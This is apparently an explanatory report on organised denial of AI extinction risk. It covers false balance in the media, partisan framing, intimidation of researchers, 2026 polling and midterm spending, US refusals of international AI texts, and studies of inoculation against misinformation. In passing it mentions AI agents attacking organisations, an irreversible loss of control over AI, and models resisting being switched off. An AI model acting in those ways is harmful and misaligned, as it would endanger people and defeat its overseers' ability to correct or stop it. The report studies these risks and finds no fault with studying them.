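Journalists can mislead readers by giving both sides of a scientific dispute equal space. US broadcasters had to present controversial subjects in a balanced way from 1949 to 1987, and the tobacco industry used this rule to insist that they cover research in its favour. Weatherall and colleagues added to their model a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The simulated policymakers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

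For the treatment that works 60 per cent of the time, two randomly chosen studies typically multiply a reader's odds by about 5. One favourable and one unfavourable study multiply them by only about 1.56, because the two nearly cancel out. A reader who starts at even odds would need about three random pairs, or about eleven balanced pairs, to become 99 per cent sure.

More than half of the climate coverage in leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002 balanced the views of scientists and contrarians, according to an analysis cited in the 2019 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues. In the paper's simulation, the public came to accept climate change when contrarians got attention in proportion to their numbers, even when they made up 20 per cent of all voices. The public stayed unsure only when contrarians got far more than their share of attention, especially when they supplied half of the messages.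 But the simulated public also accepted climate change much later than Americans really did, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

Experiments suggest that even brief exposure to dissent can affect people's views. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite one in which a single dissenting opinion made people less confident that the science was good enough to guide policy. David Morin reports another in which 208 people read part of a debate with a sceptic. Reading it could change their views, but the effect depended on the subject of the debate.

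Giving two sides equal time creates a false balance only when the evidence strongly favours one of them. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes the alternative, which is to give each position weight in proportion to the evidence for it. Nobody can say what that proportion is for the claim that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. About half of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, so a programme with one worried expert and one sceptic may be representative. A debate between someone who is sure of doom and someone who has no concerns at all would leave out most of the field. Equal time would be misleading if the dispute were over a documented event, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

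### Party identity

People who can't check the science have to decide whom to trust, and many base that choice on politics. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that people accept someone as an expert only if that person's conclusions fit the values of their own group. Someone who reasons like this could hear that 90 of 100 scientists disagree with his party and decide that the other ten are the only real scientists. In PsyPost, Kahan describes the tendency to read evidence this way as "pretty symmetric across the political spectrum".

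A campaign that can tie a warning to one party no longer has to dispute the evidence. Climate change is the clearest example. American concern about it peaked in 2008 and fell until 2011, while the scientific evidence grew stronger. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite research which found that political leaders and advocacy groups guided public opinion on the subject. *Below the Surface* also cites evidence that governments and automated accounts have promoted both sides of scientific disputes to wear down a consensus.

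AI risk could become partisan in the same way, because the process doesn't depend on what the science is about. But a campaign to make it partisan would start from a worse position than the one against climate science, because concern about AI still crossed party lines in September 2026. The most obvious way to change that is for a party's leader to call the danger a hoax, as Trump had just done.

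### Attacks that make it costly to speak

Opponents can also make scientists afraid to speak. In the United States and some other countries, people can use freedom-of-information laws to demand scientists' emails and then search them for embarrassing sentences. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a study based on interviews with scientists who had received such requests. All of them had changed how they communicated. Many censored themselves, others switched to the telephone, and a minority felt less free to express research ideas.

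Public attacks can have a similar effect. Critics of the climatologist Stephen Schneider often quoted his remark that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios", but left out the end of the passage, where he hoped scientists could be both effective and honest. Brysse and colleagues suggest that fear of such treatment is one reason scientists understate their findings. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University told Lewandowsky he couldn't help thinking that the attacks on him made him "water down" what he said. His account is direct evidence of what seepage is supposed to involve, though people are not always good judges of their own motives.

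An attack that silences one researcher can keep many others silent too. Suppose ten researchers privately share a worry. The first will voice it whatever the others do, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten end up speaking. If an attack makes the first researcher wait until someone else has spoken, nobody speaks, and an outsider would conclude that no one is worried.

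This mechanism probably works in almost the same way for AI. AI company employees may have even more to lose than university scientists because technology companies generally bind their researchers with non-disclosure agreements and must approve their publications, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues note. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day entries on *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous. Critics of the extinction warnings can face pressure too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired one such critic, Timnit Gebru, after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models.

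### Where the comparison with tobacco and climate breaks down

Tobacco companies had to create the appearance of a dispute, whereas AI researchers do disagree about the risk of extinction. A lobbyist who says that experts are divided on it is right, even if he says so only to help his client. An organised campaign could delay a consensus that would otherwise form, but nobody can observe how much agreement there would be without one.

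Calls for more evidence are also harder to judge. Casper and colleagues set three statements side by side with their subjects blacked out. One came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a climate sceptic in 1990 and one from members of Congress who opposed California's AI safety bill in 2024. The statements are hard to tell apart because all three asked for better evidence before the government acted. This shows that people can use the argument against a real danger, but they can also use it against an imaginary one. Casper and colleagues warn against lumping together everyone who makes it.

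The argument has a particular weakness when the feared event has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke up on its tenth launch. If every flight had a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there was still a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) that the first nine would all go well. Similarly, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about the risk from much more capable AI.

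AI companies have also behaved differently from tobacco and oil companies. Tobacco companies denied a danger that their own research had confirmed, and Exxon kept quiet about its accurate climate forecasts from the late 1970s. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. That makes those three companies, at least, unlikely to simply repeat the tobacco strategy. They still control much of the evidence, though, and could publish it selectively in ways that overstate some risks and understate others. For example, a company may publish an alarming result because it shows how powerful its model is, but withhold a dull one that shows its safeguards don't work.

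The harm done by a delay may depend mostly on how much time is left to act. A campaign that delays action by ten years can lead to many deaths, as the tobacco campaign probably did, but governments can still act afterwards. A ten-year delay would remove any chance of preventing an irreversible loss of control over AI if that loss were seven years away, but might do little harm if it were 40 years away. The people who expect AI to advance fastest therefore have the most reason to fear organised denial. But a short timescale would also give deniers less time, whereas the tobacco industry kept its dispute going for decades.

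### How opposition can improve a consensus

In models like the one Weatherall and colleagues used, groups that share every result quickly can settle on the wrong answer after a chance run of misleading results. Groups that disagree for longer are often more likely to find the right answer, because some members keep testing the alternative. However, if a propagandist is at work, a long dispute also provides more unfavourable results to share, which can mislead the public.

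Hostile criticism can produce useful knowledge. Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that the papers on the supposed pause taught climatologists more about why temperatures vary from decade to decade. All of the papers supported the theory that the contrarians had attacked. AI researchers could benefit in the same way, because their weak claims are easier to find. The UN panel cited a 2015 paper to support a statement about today's methods of controlling AI, and a hostile reader would have good reason to check that citation. Replacing it with current evidence would make the panel's report more convincing to everyone.

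However, scientists learn from an objection only the first time they answer it. Answering it again takes time they could have spent on research. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author for the IPCC, thinks this is part of the purpose of climate denial campaigns, which he says try to "distract you and get you to waste your time".

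## What has organised denial done to agreement on AI risk so far?

There is little sign that organised denial has weakened agreement about AI risk among researchers. Republicans' and Democrats' views on AI risk may have diverged since Donald Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026, but the polls that suggest this used different questions. The US government's refusals to back several international texts on AI all came before those posts, and its stated reasons were mostly about regulation and sovereignty.

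### Researchers after September 2026

Researchers who felt intimidated would presumably sign fewer public warnings, sign them anonymously or soften the wording. The number of signatures has not fallen. Fellows of the Royal Society wrote their letter about the pace of AI two days after Trump's posts, and in October hundreds of scientists signed the letter on AI and cybersecurity.

Neither letter is a clean test of the effect of organised denial. The Royal Society's fellows mostly work outside the United States, so an American president or super PAC can't do them much harm. The cybersecurity letter doesn't mention extinction, but that could be either because the scientists were afraid of being called doomers or because they were writing about cybersecurity.

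No survey seems to have asked researchers the same question before and after the attacks. The closest substitute is a collection of quotations that Senator Bernie Sanders posted on 2 December and NDTV Profit reproduced. Most of the quotations he dates are from before September, but two are from November. Alexandr Wang of Meta found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. These remarks are little evidence about whether junior researchers have decided to keep quiet. Sanders picked them to support a bill, and both men are senior enough to speak freely.

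Self-censorship is hard to document because people who keep quiet leave no record. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day entries on *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous, but they date from July, before the September attacks. The anonymous share was higher in the 2024 letter from AI company employees, at six of 13 signatories, but 13 people are far too few to establish a trend.

Pressure from employers is better documented. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their shares. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. The reported pressure came more than a year before the industry launched its super PACs, and at a company whose chief executive had signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. An employer can have commercial reasons to silence staff even if it agrees with them about the danger, so such pressure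 is not evidence of denial.

Nobody appears to have interviewed the AI researchers who were attacked in September, although others have interviewed climate scientists whose emails opponents had demanded. Such interviews would be more informative than any count of signatures, especially if they also included sceptics who feel unable to speak.

### Opinion by party

Trump's posts would probably affect Republicans most, so if the posts worked as denial, Republican concern should have fallen while Democratic concern stayed about the same.

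The parties differed little beforehand. In an April 2025 poll, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that party made no significant difference to people's views on regulating AI after controlling for age, income, education and similar traits (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports small party differences in May 2026 on whether protecting the public should come before innovation.

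*On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 85 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. News reports cited these figures in September, but the university had published them on 20 July, eight weeks before Trump's posts, so they aren't evidence that Republicans ignored him.

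Three later polls give results by party. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the AP-NORC poll. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The table also includes the Public First poll that The Blaze reported. It was under way on the day of the posts and grouped respondents by their 2024 vote.

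| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| UMass Amherst, April 2025 | The government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| University of Maryland, July 2026 | A new federal agency should oversee AI | 85% | 79% | 6 |
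| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Georgia voters, October 2026 | The government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The gaps were 6 to 12 points before the posts and 16 to 25 points afterwards. This looks like the start of polarisation, but every row uses a different question, and the wording matters a great deal. In the same Fox News poll of May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. A pollster could therefore have found a wide gap four months before Trump's posts. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties agreed that the government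 should keep AI under human control, although the parties were far apart on speed. A Republican who wants to beat China might well call the current pace about right and still worry about losing control.

Sampling error is also a problem. In a poll of 400 people from each party, the margin of error is about 7 points for the gap between the parties and about 10 points for the change in that gap from one such poll to the next. A rise in the gap from 7 to 14 points could therefore be sampling error alone, but a rise from 6 to 25 on the same question would be hard to explain that way.

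A wider gap doesn't show which party moved, either. Democrats may have become more worried because Trump was not, or because their candidates were campaigning against data centres. The results on regulation fit a shift among Democrats slightly better than one among Republicans. In 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats wanted strict regulation. In Georgia in October 2026, 61 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats wanted the government to do more. One state can't represent the country, but these figures give no sign that Republicans had lost interest in regulation.

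Many Republicans evidently didn't accept that the danger was a hoax. The answers in the Public First poll add up to 61 per cent of people on the right who saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72 per cent on the left. In October a quarter of Republicans still rated the risk of extinction as high. A randomised experiment on Republicans could measure the effect of the posts themselves.

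### How the industry's candidates did

Election results can show whether opposing the AI industry ended political careers, which would give other politicians a reason to keep quiet. But the super PACs' advertisements seldom mentioned AI, so the results aren't evidence of whether voters came to doubt the risk.

The closest race to this was the Democratic primary in New York in June, where Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores. He came a close second, although three AI-focused committees had spent more to support him, nearly $19 million (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. New York had already enacted the AI safety law that made Bores a target.

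Elsewhere, the campaign spending had little effect. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries. In July, Axios judged that no candidates were clearly winning or losing because of AI alone.

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided contested races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican candidates for the House, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on each of them.

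A super PAC can report a high success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that candidates backed by the cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its success rate was 91 per cent overall but 56 per cent in the races where its money could have made a difference. White finds that the AI super PACs followed the same pattern and spent most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates.

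Some evidence suggests that voters punished the AI industry, though it is not conclusive. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the election result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors, and gives the example of Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado after making support for AI regulation central to his campaign. In an exit poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision.

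But Democrats did well nearly everywhere in November. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that many saw the results as a rebuke over the Iran war and fuel prices. If voters had been rejecting the industry in particular, Republicans backed by Public First, which wants more regulation, should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either group lost.

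The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for separate reasons. Georgia voters who opposed building more of them mainly mentioned the environment, water, electricity and the quality of life nearby. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Those results are bad for the industry, but someone can vote against a data centre without having any opinion on superintelligence.

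Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the view that a major purpose of super PACs such as Leading the Future was "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a position on AI regulation. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers. If it succeeded, some legislators will have quietly dropped bills, but nobody seems to have looked for such cases. At least some politicians were not deterred. In December, Sanders announced that he would work on a law to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

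The threat may have weakened somewhat. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, and in October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The group still intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

### US refusals and votes

The US government could have turned down international texts on AI because it thought the danger was imaginary. Its record since 2025 is more mixed than that:

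- **Paris, February 2025.** The United States did not sign the summit statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry.
- **International AI Safety Report, February 2026.** The United States nominated nobody to the report's advisory panel, although it was among the countries that had commissioned the report at Bletchley Park. It does not seem to have given a public reason.
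- **United Nations, February 2026.** The General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US representative objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** The United States endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in India, as did China and more than 80 other countries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

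Britain also refused to sign in Paris, but for almost the opposite reason. Its government thought the statement did too little on national security and was unclear about global governance. The Paris text barely mentioned catastrophic risk, so a government could reject it without rejecting any warning of catastrophe. Vance's speech came closest to denial when he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", because he was mocking a concern instead of answering it.

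Objecting to UN oversight is not denial of risk, because a government could believe that AI might kill everyone and still think the UN would handle it badly. Rivalry with China isn't denial either, since a country that fears a weapon may want even more to have it first. NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* reports that Trump called the danger a hoax, which denies the risk, and argued in the same posts that the United States must not lose the race with China, which is a reason to accept the risk.

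All four decisions came before the September attacks, so those attacks can't have caused them. The Paris refusal also came six months before Leading the Future was founded. Technology investors who oppose regulation had access to Trump from the start of his term and may have influenced him privately, but his government's general dislike of international bodies is enough to explain the votes.

Eleven days after the "hoax" posts, Trump's government made an agreement with China that is hard to reconcile with them. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. The two governments planned another exchange by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The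 Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

The agreement is thin, though. An "incident" could mean an ordinary cyberattack, and the leaders may have agreed partly to have something to announce after the summit. Still, four days later Trump also signed the voluntary accord with AI companies, so he seems willing to accept arrangements about AI risk if no international body can enforce them.

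The refusals do harm whatever their motive. The International AI Safety Report lacks the backing of the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. A government that wants to ignore the UN panel can cite the US vote against it, though neither fact affects whether the panel's findings are correct.

### Eleven weeks of evidence

Sanders posted his list of warnings eleven weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax. American concern about climate change took about three years to fall after its peak in 2008, so a similar decline in concern about AI would barely have begun. The wider gaps between the parties in October are the best candidate for an early effect, but the wording may explain them.

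Denial may also have slowed the rise in concern without reversing it. AI agents attacked real organisations in the summer of 2026, and stories about further incidents continued through the autumn. Concern might have risen faster if nobody had called the risk a hoax, but no poll can measure how much faster.

The easiest way to learn more would be to repeat the University of Maryland's question about a federal agency, word for word. If Republican support stayed near 79 per cent in 2027, that would be good evidence against a lasting effect on Republican views of regulation. If it fell to 60 per cent while Democratic support stayed at 85 per cent, Trump's posts and the campaigns around them would be obvious possible causes.

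## What counters organised denial, and does it work?

In most experiments, denial does less damage to people's beliefs if someone warns them about it beforehand or rebuts it immediately. The benefit is usually modest and can fade within weeks. Nearly all of these experiments concern climate change or vaccines, where scientists agree far more than AI researchers do. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI risk.

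### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people that someone may try to mislead them, and showing them a weakened version of the misleading argument with a rebuttal before they encounter it at full strength. The idea dates from the early 1960s and is based on an analogy with vaccination.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, tested inoculation on 2,167 people recruited online. They first asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to rate six common claims by opponents of climate science. The most familiar and convincing claim was that scientists have reached no consensus, so the researchers used a real petition that makes this claim and is said to be signed by more than 31,000 American scientists.

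Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, read what the researchers had assigned to them, and then estimated again. There were four texts:

- The consensus message was a pie chart showing that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree.
- The petition was an exact copy, without its source.
- The short warning said that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree a lot, when they hardly disagree at all.
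- The detailed warning added facts about the petition. For example, its signatories included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and fewer than 1 per cent had a background in climate science.

| What participants saw, in order | Change in their estimate, in points |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle | +0.4 |
| Consensus message | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| Consensus message, petition | −0.5 |
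| Consensus message, short warning, petition | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, both warnings, petition | +12.7 |

The petition completely cancelled the effect of the consensus message. The short warning preserved about a third of that effect, and the two warnings together preserved about two thirds. The two warnings also worked on Republicans, whose estimates fell by 8 points when they read the message and the petition without a warning, but rose by 11 points when they also read both warnings.

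These effects are large, but on a narrow outcome. The texts had little effect on whether people believed climate change was real or how much they worried about it. The warnings also repeated that scientists agree, so some of their effect may come from people being told this twice. The detailed warning refuted the specific petition that people were about to read, but outside an experiment, it is seldom possible to know in advance what campaigners will publish.

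Warning people about a general technique for misleading them avoids that last problem. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, gave Americans a news article that presented climate scientists and contrarians as evenly matched. People who read only the article estimated scientists' agreement at 63.5 per cent on average, compared with 68.9 per cent in a control group. The average was 70 per cent among those who first read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. This kind of warning would be the easiest to adapt to AI because it doesn't depend on a figure like 97 per cent.

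### How long the protection lasts

Maertens, Anseel and van der Linden (2020), in *Combatting climate change misinformation*, repeated the petition experiment but waited a week before showing people the petition. The inoculation still worked, although the effect of the consensus message had partly faded.

A longer study, *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), found more decay. The effect (Cohen's *d*) was 0.74 immediately after people read the inoculation, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, by which time the evidence for any effect was weak. People who read the text again after about a week still showed an effect of 0.48 at 29 days, though this was not significantly better than a single reading. An online game that teaches manipulation techniques had no significant effect after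 nine days. How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how much people remembered.

Inoculation also does worse under more realistic conditions. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, showed 6,816 people 20 real posts from opponents of climate science and climate policy. They tried six inoculations, including a reminder that scientists agree and one that scientists deserve trust, and found that they gave almost no protection. This is most likely because the inoculations were general reminders, while van der Linden's detailed warning refuted one particular text.

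In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed people a 90-second video about emotional manipulation while they scrolled through a simulated feed. Google has shown similar videos to millions of people. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when researchers had written every post and the feed contained no other kind of manipulation. With real posts, it made no clear difference.

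A widely cited review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, was more favourable, but *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) has since raised serious doubts about its methods. Participants in *Inoculation hesitancy* (Johnson and Madsen, 2024) also thought that other people needed inoculation more than they did, and people who think this may not watch an inoculation video.

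### Answering deniers in public

The psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch studied what happens when an advocate for science answers a denier in a debate. They ran six online experiments with 1,773 people, five about vaccination and one about climate change, in which participants heard or read a denier's arguments. The advocate either was absent, corrected the facts, exposed the denier's technique, or did both. If the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100 per cent safe, for instance, the advocate could describe the vaccine's safety record or point out that no medical product could meet that standard.

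The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Correcting the facts reduced the damage to people's attitudes by 0.21 standard deviations and to their intentions, such as whether to get vaccinated, by 0.33. Exposing the denier's technique reduced the damage to each by 0.31. Combining the two approaches was not detectably better than using one. The rebuttals did not backfire, even among American conservatives, who were the most receptive to the denier and seemed to benefit most from the rebuttals.

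However, in five of the six experiments the debate usually left people less favourable to the scientific position than before, even when an advocate took part. An advocate should therefore refuse to appear if the refusal would cancel the debate. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes similar guidance from the World Health Organization against giving a denier centre stage. The experiments measured opinions only immediately after the debate, so they can't show whether the benefit lasted.

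Journalists can also change how they present a debate. Schmid and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on 887 people, who watched a mock television discussion about vaccination. Inviting five advocates and one denier, instead of three of each, made no detectable difference to the denier's influence. Warning viewers beforehand that a balanced debate can give a false impression of the evidence did reduce it, at least among university students. That warning would suit a debate about a documented event, but not one about the probability of extinction, on which experts disagree.

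### Proposals made for AI

In 2018, Seth Baum warned that companies might use scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation, and later that year he proposed nine countermeasures. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* summarises them. The first five are meant to prevent misinformation and the other four to correct it. Baum put prevention first because people still remember false information after they accept a correction.

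| Baum's proposal | Closest attempt so far |
|---|---|
| Educate prominent voices | Fellowships for video creators |
| Make spreading misinformation costly to people's reputations | Reports exposing fake "journalists", after which Leading the Future ended a contract |
| Mobilise against institutions that spread it | Public First's election spending, though this is mainly about regulation |
| Draw media attention to constructive debates | Public events such as the one at Harvard |
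| Make it illegal, as in a US case against the tobacco industry | Apparently none |
| Build expert consensus and publicise it | Joint statements and the International AI Safety Report |
| Address people's motives for believing it | Apparently none |
| Inoculate people | No published test |
| Explain in detail why a false claim is false | The 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack |

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these attempts reduced false beliefs. Some proposals rest on plausible comparisons. Baum likens AI researchers to television weather forecasters, whom the public trusts on climate change although their expertise is in short-term weather. Training helped forecasters understand the climate better, and he thinks it could also help AI researchers who don't specialise in superintelligence to understand that subject. He also suspects that people doubt superintelligence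 because it threatens their self-worth, and suggests pairing claims about it with messages that affirm people's self-worth.

Most of the measures on the list are difficult to apply because someone has to decide what counts as misinformation. Baum recognises that errors in either direction can lead to disaster, since people might build a dangerous superintelligence or fail to build one that could have prevented a catastrophe. But he also wants the media to avoid debates about whether misinformation might be correct. That makes sense for claims that the evidence has refuted, but it has not refuted the claim that superintelligence is a long way off.

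Roman Yampolskiy's 2021 paper on AI risk scepticism also suggests interventions, which are aimed mainly at AI researchers and rely heavily on education. The evidence for that approach is mixed. Newcomers at the Harvard event often became more worried after an hour of argument, but eight weeks of discussion barely changed the sceptics' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Education may therefore persuade researchers who have never heard the arguments, but probably not those who know and reject them.

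### Changing the institutions

Inoculation and rebuttal don't work against campaigns that make no false claims about AI, and most of Leading the Future's advertisements make none. Changes to institutions can address some of the methods that persuasion can't.

**Disclosure of funding** helps against disguised sponsorship. People who watched paid TikTok videos about China's progress in AI could have discounted them if they had known that Build American AI funded the campaign. A disclosure rule would have to cover both sides, because Public First Action doesn't name all its donors either. But people can't judge whether a claim is true from its sponsor's name, and Leading the Future's largest donors are already public.

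Knowing how many studies exist helps more against the selective sharing of genuine studies. In the earlier example, a lobbyist misled an official with five genuine studies, each with only four successes in ten trials. Suppose she had seen in a public register that researchers ran 30 such studies and that only these five had four successes or fewer. About 17 per cent of studies should have results that poor if the treatment works 60 per cent of the time, and about 63 per cent should if it works 40 per cent of the time. Five such studies out of 30 therefore favour the 60 per cent rate by (0.17/0.63)⁵ × (0.83/0.37)²⁵, or roughly a million to one. AI companies could register their safety tests before running them, which would make it harder to publish only the reassuring results, or only the alarming ones.

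**Recording dissent openly** addresses both self-censorship and the suspicion that a panel forced its members to agree. The rules for the first International AI Safety Report allowed dissenting footnotes, but the UN panel did not show where its members differed. An anonymous vote on each main finding would be more informative and would protect members who fear attacks from either camp.

**Appointing authors with diverse views** makes an assessment harder to dismiss as the work of one faction. It may also help the assessment reach people who trust only experts who share their values. The involvement of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor does this to some extent for the International AI Safety Report. But reserving seats for each opinion regardless of the evidence would bring false balance into the assessment itself.

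**Published predictions** make it harder for people to change their claims after the fact. Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis would fail if an AI system did serious damage without earlier warning from weaker ones. Predictions like this let onlookers judge a minority by its record, even if it never changes its mind. They can settle only part of the dispute, though, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction.

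### What can go wrong

Countermeasures against denial can silence honest critics. Mind Matters complains that accusations of "AI denialism" smear thoughtful people as mentally disordered. Exposing denial techniques carries a similar risk, because an honest request for evidence can look just like a demand for impossible proof. When Heidy Khlaaf objects that nobody has measured the risk of extinction, an advocate trained to spot denial could call her objection a denial technique and convince the audience without answering it.

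Inoculation doesn't depend on the truth of the message it protects, so deniers can use it too. Donald Trump's "hoax" posts take roughly the same form, warning readers that people with bad motives will try to frighten them. A reader who accepts that warning may dismiss the next open letter before reading it. General warnings can also make people more suspicious of accurate news, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

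Overstating the consensus is a particular danger in warnings about AI. The climate experiment's short warning was accurate because almost all climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. If a campaigner replaced "climate change" with "extinction by AI", the warning would be false, and opponents could prove it with any survey of AI researchers. The same experiment suggests that this could hurt the campaigner, since the detailed warning worked partly by exposing who had really signed the petition. Opponents could do the same to anyone who presented the 71,390 signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence* as a count of experts, since the signatories include non-experts such as Prince Harry.

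These remedies can at best help people see the existing evidence accurately, and there is little evidence about extinction. For narrower questions, such as whether models resist being switched off, AI researchers could build something like climate science's temperature record if people outside AI companies designed the tests, repeated them on each new model and published every result.
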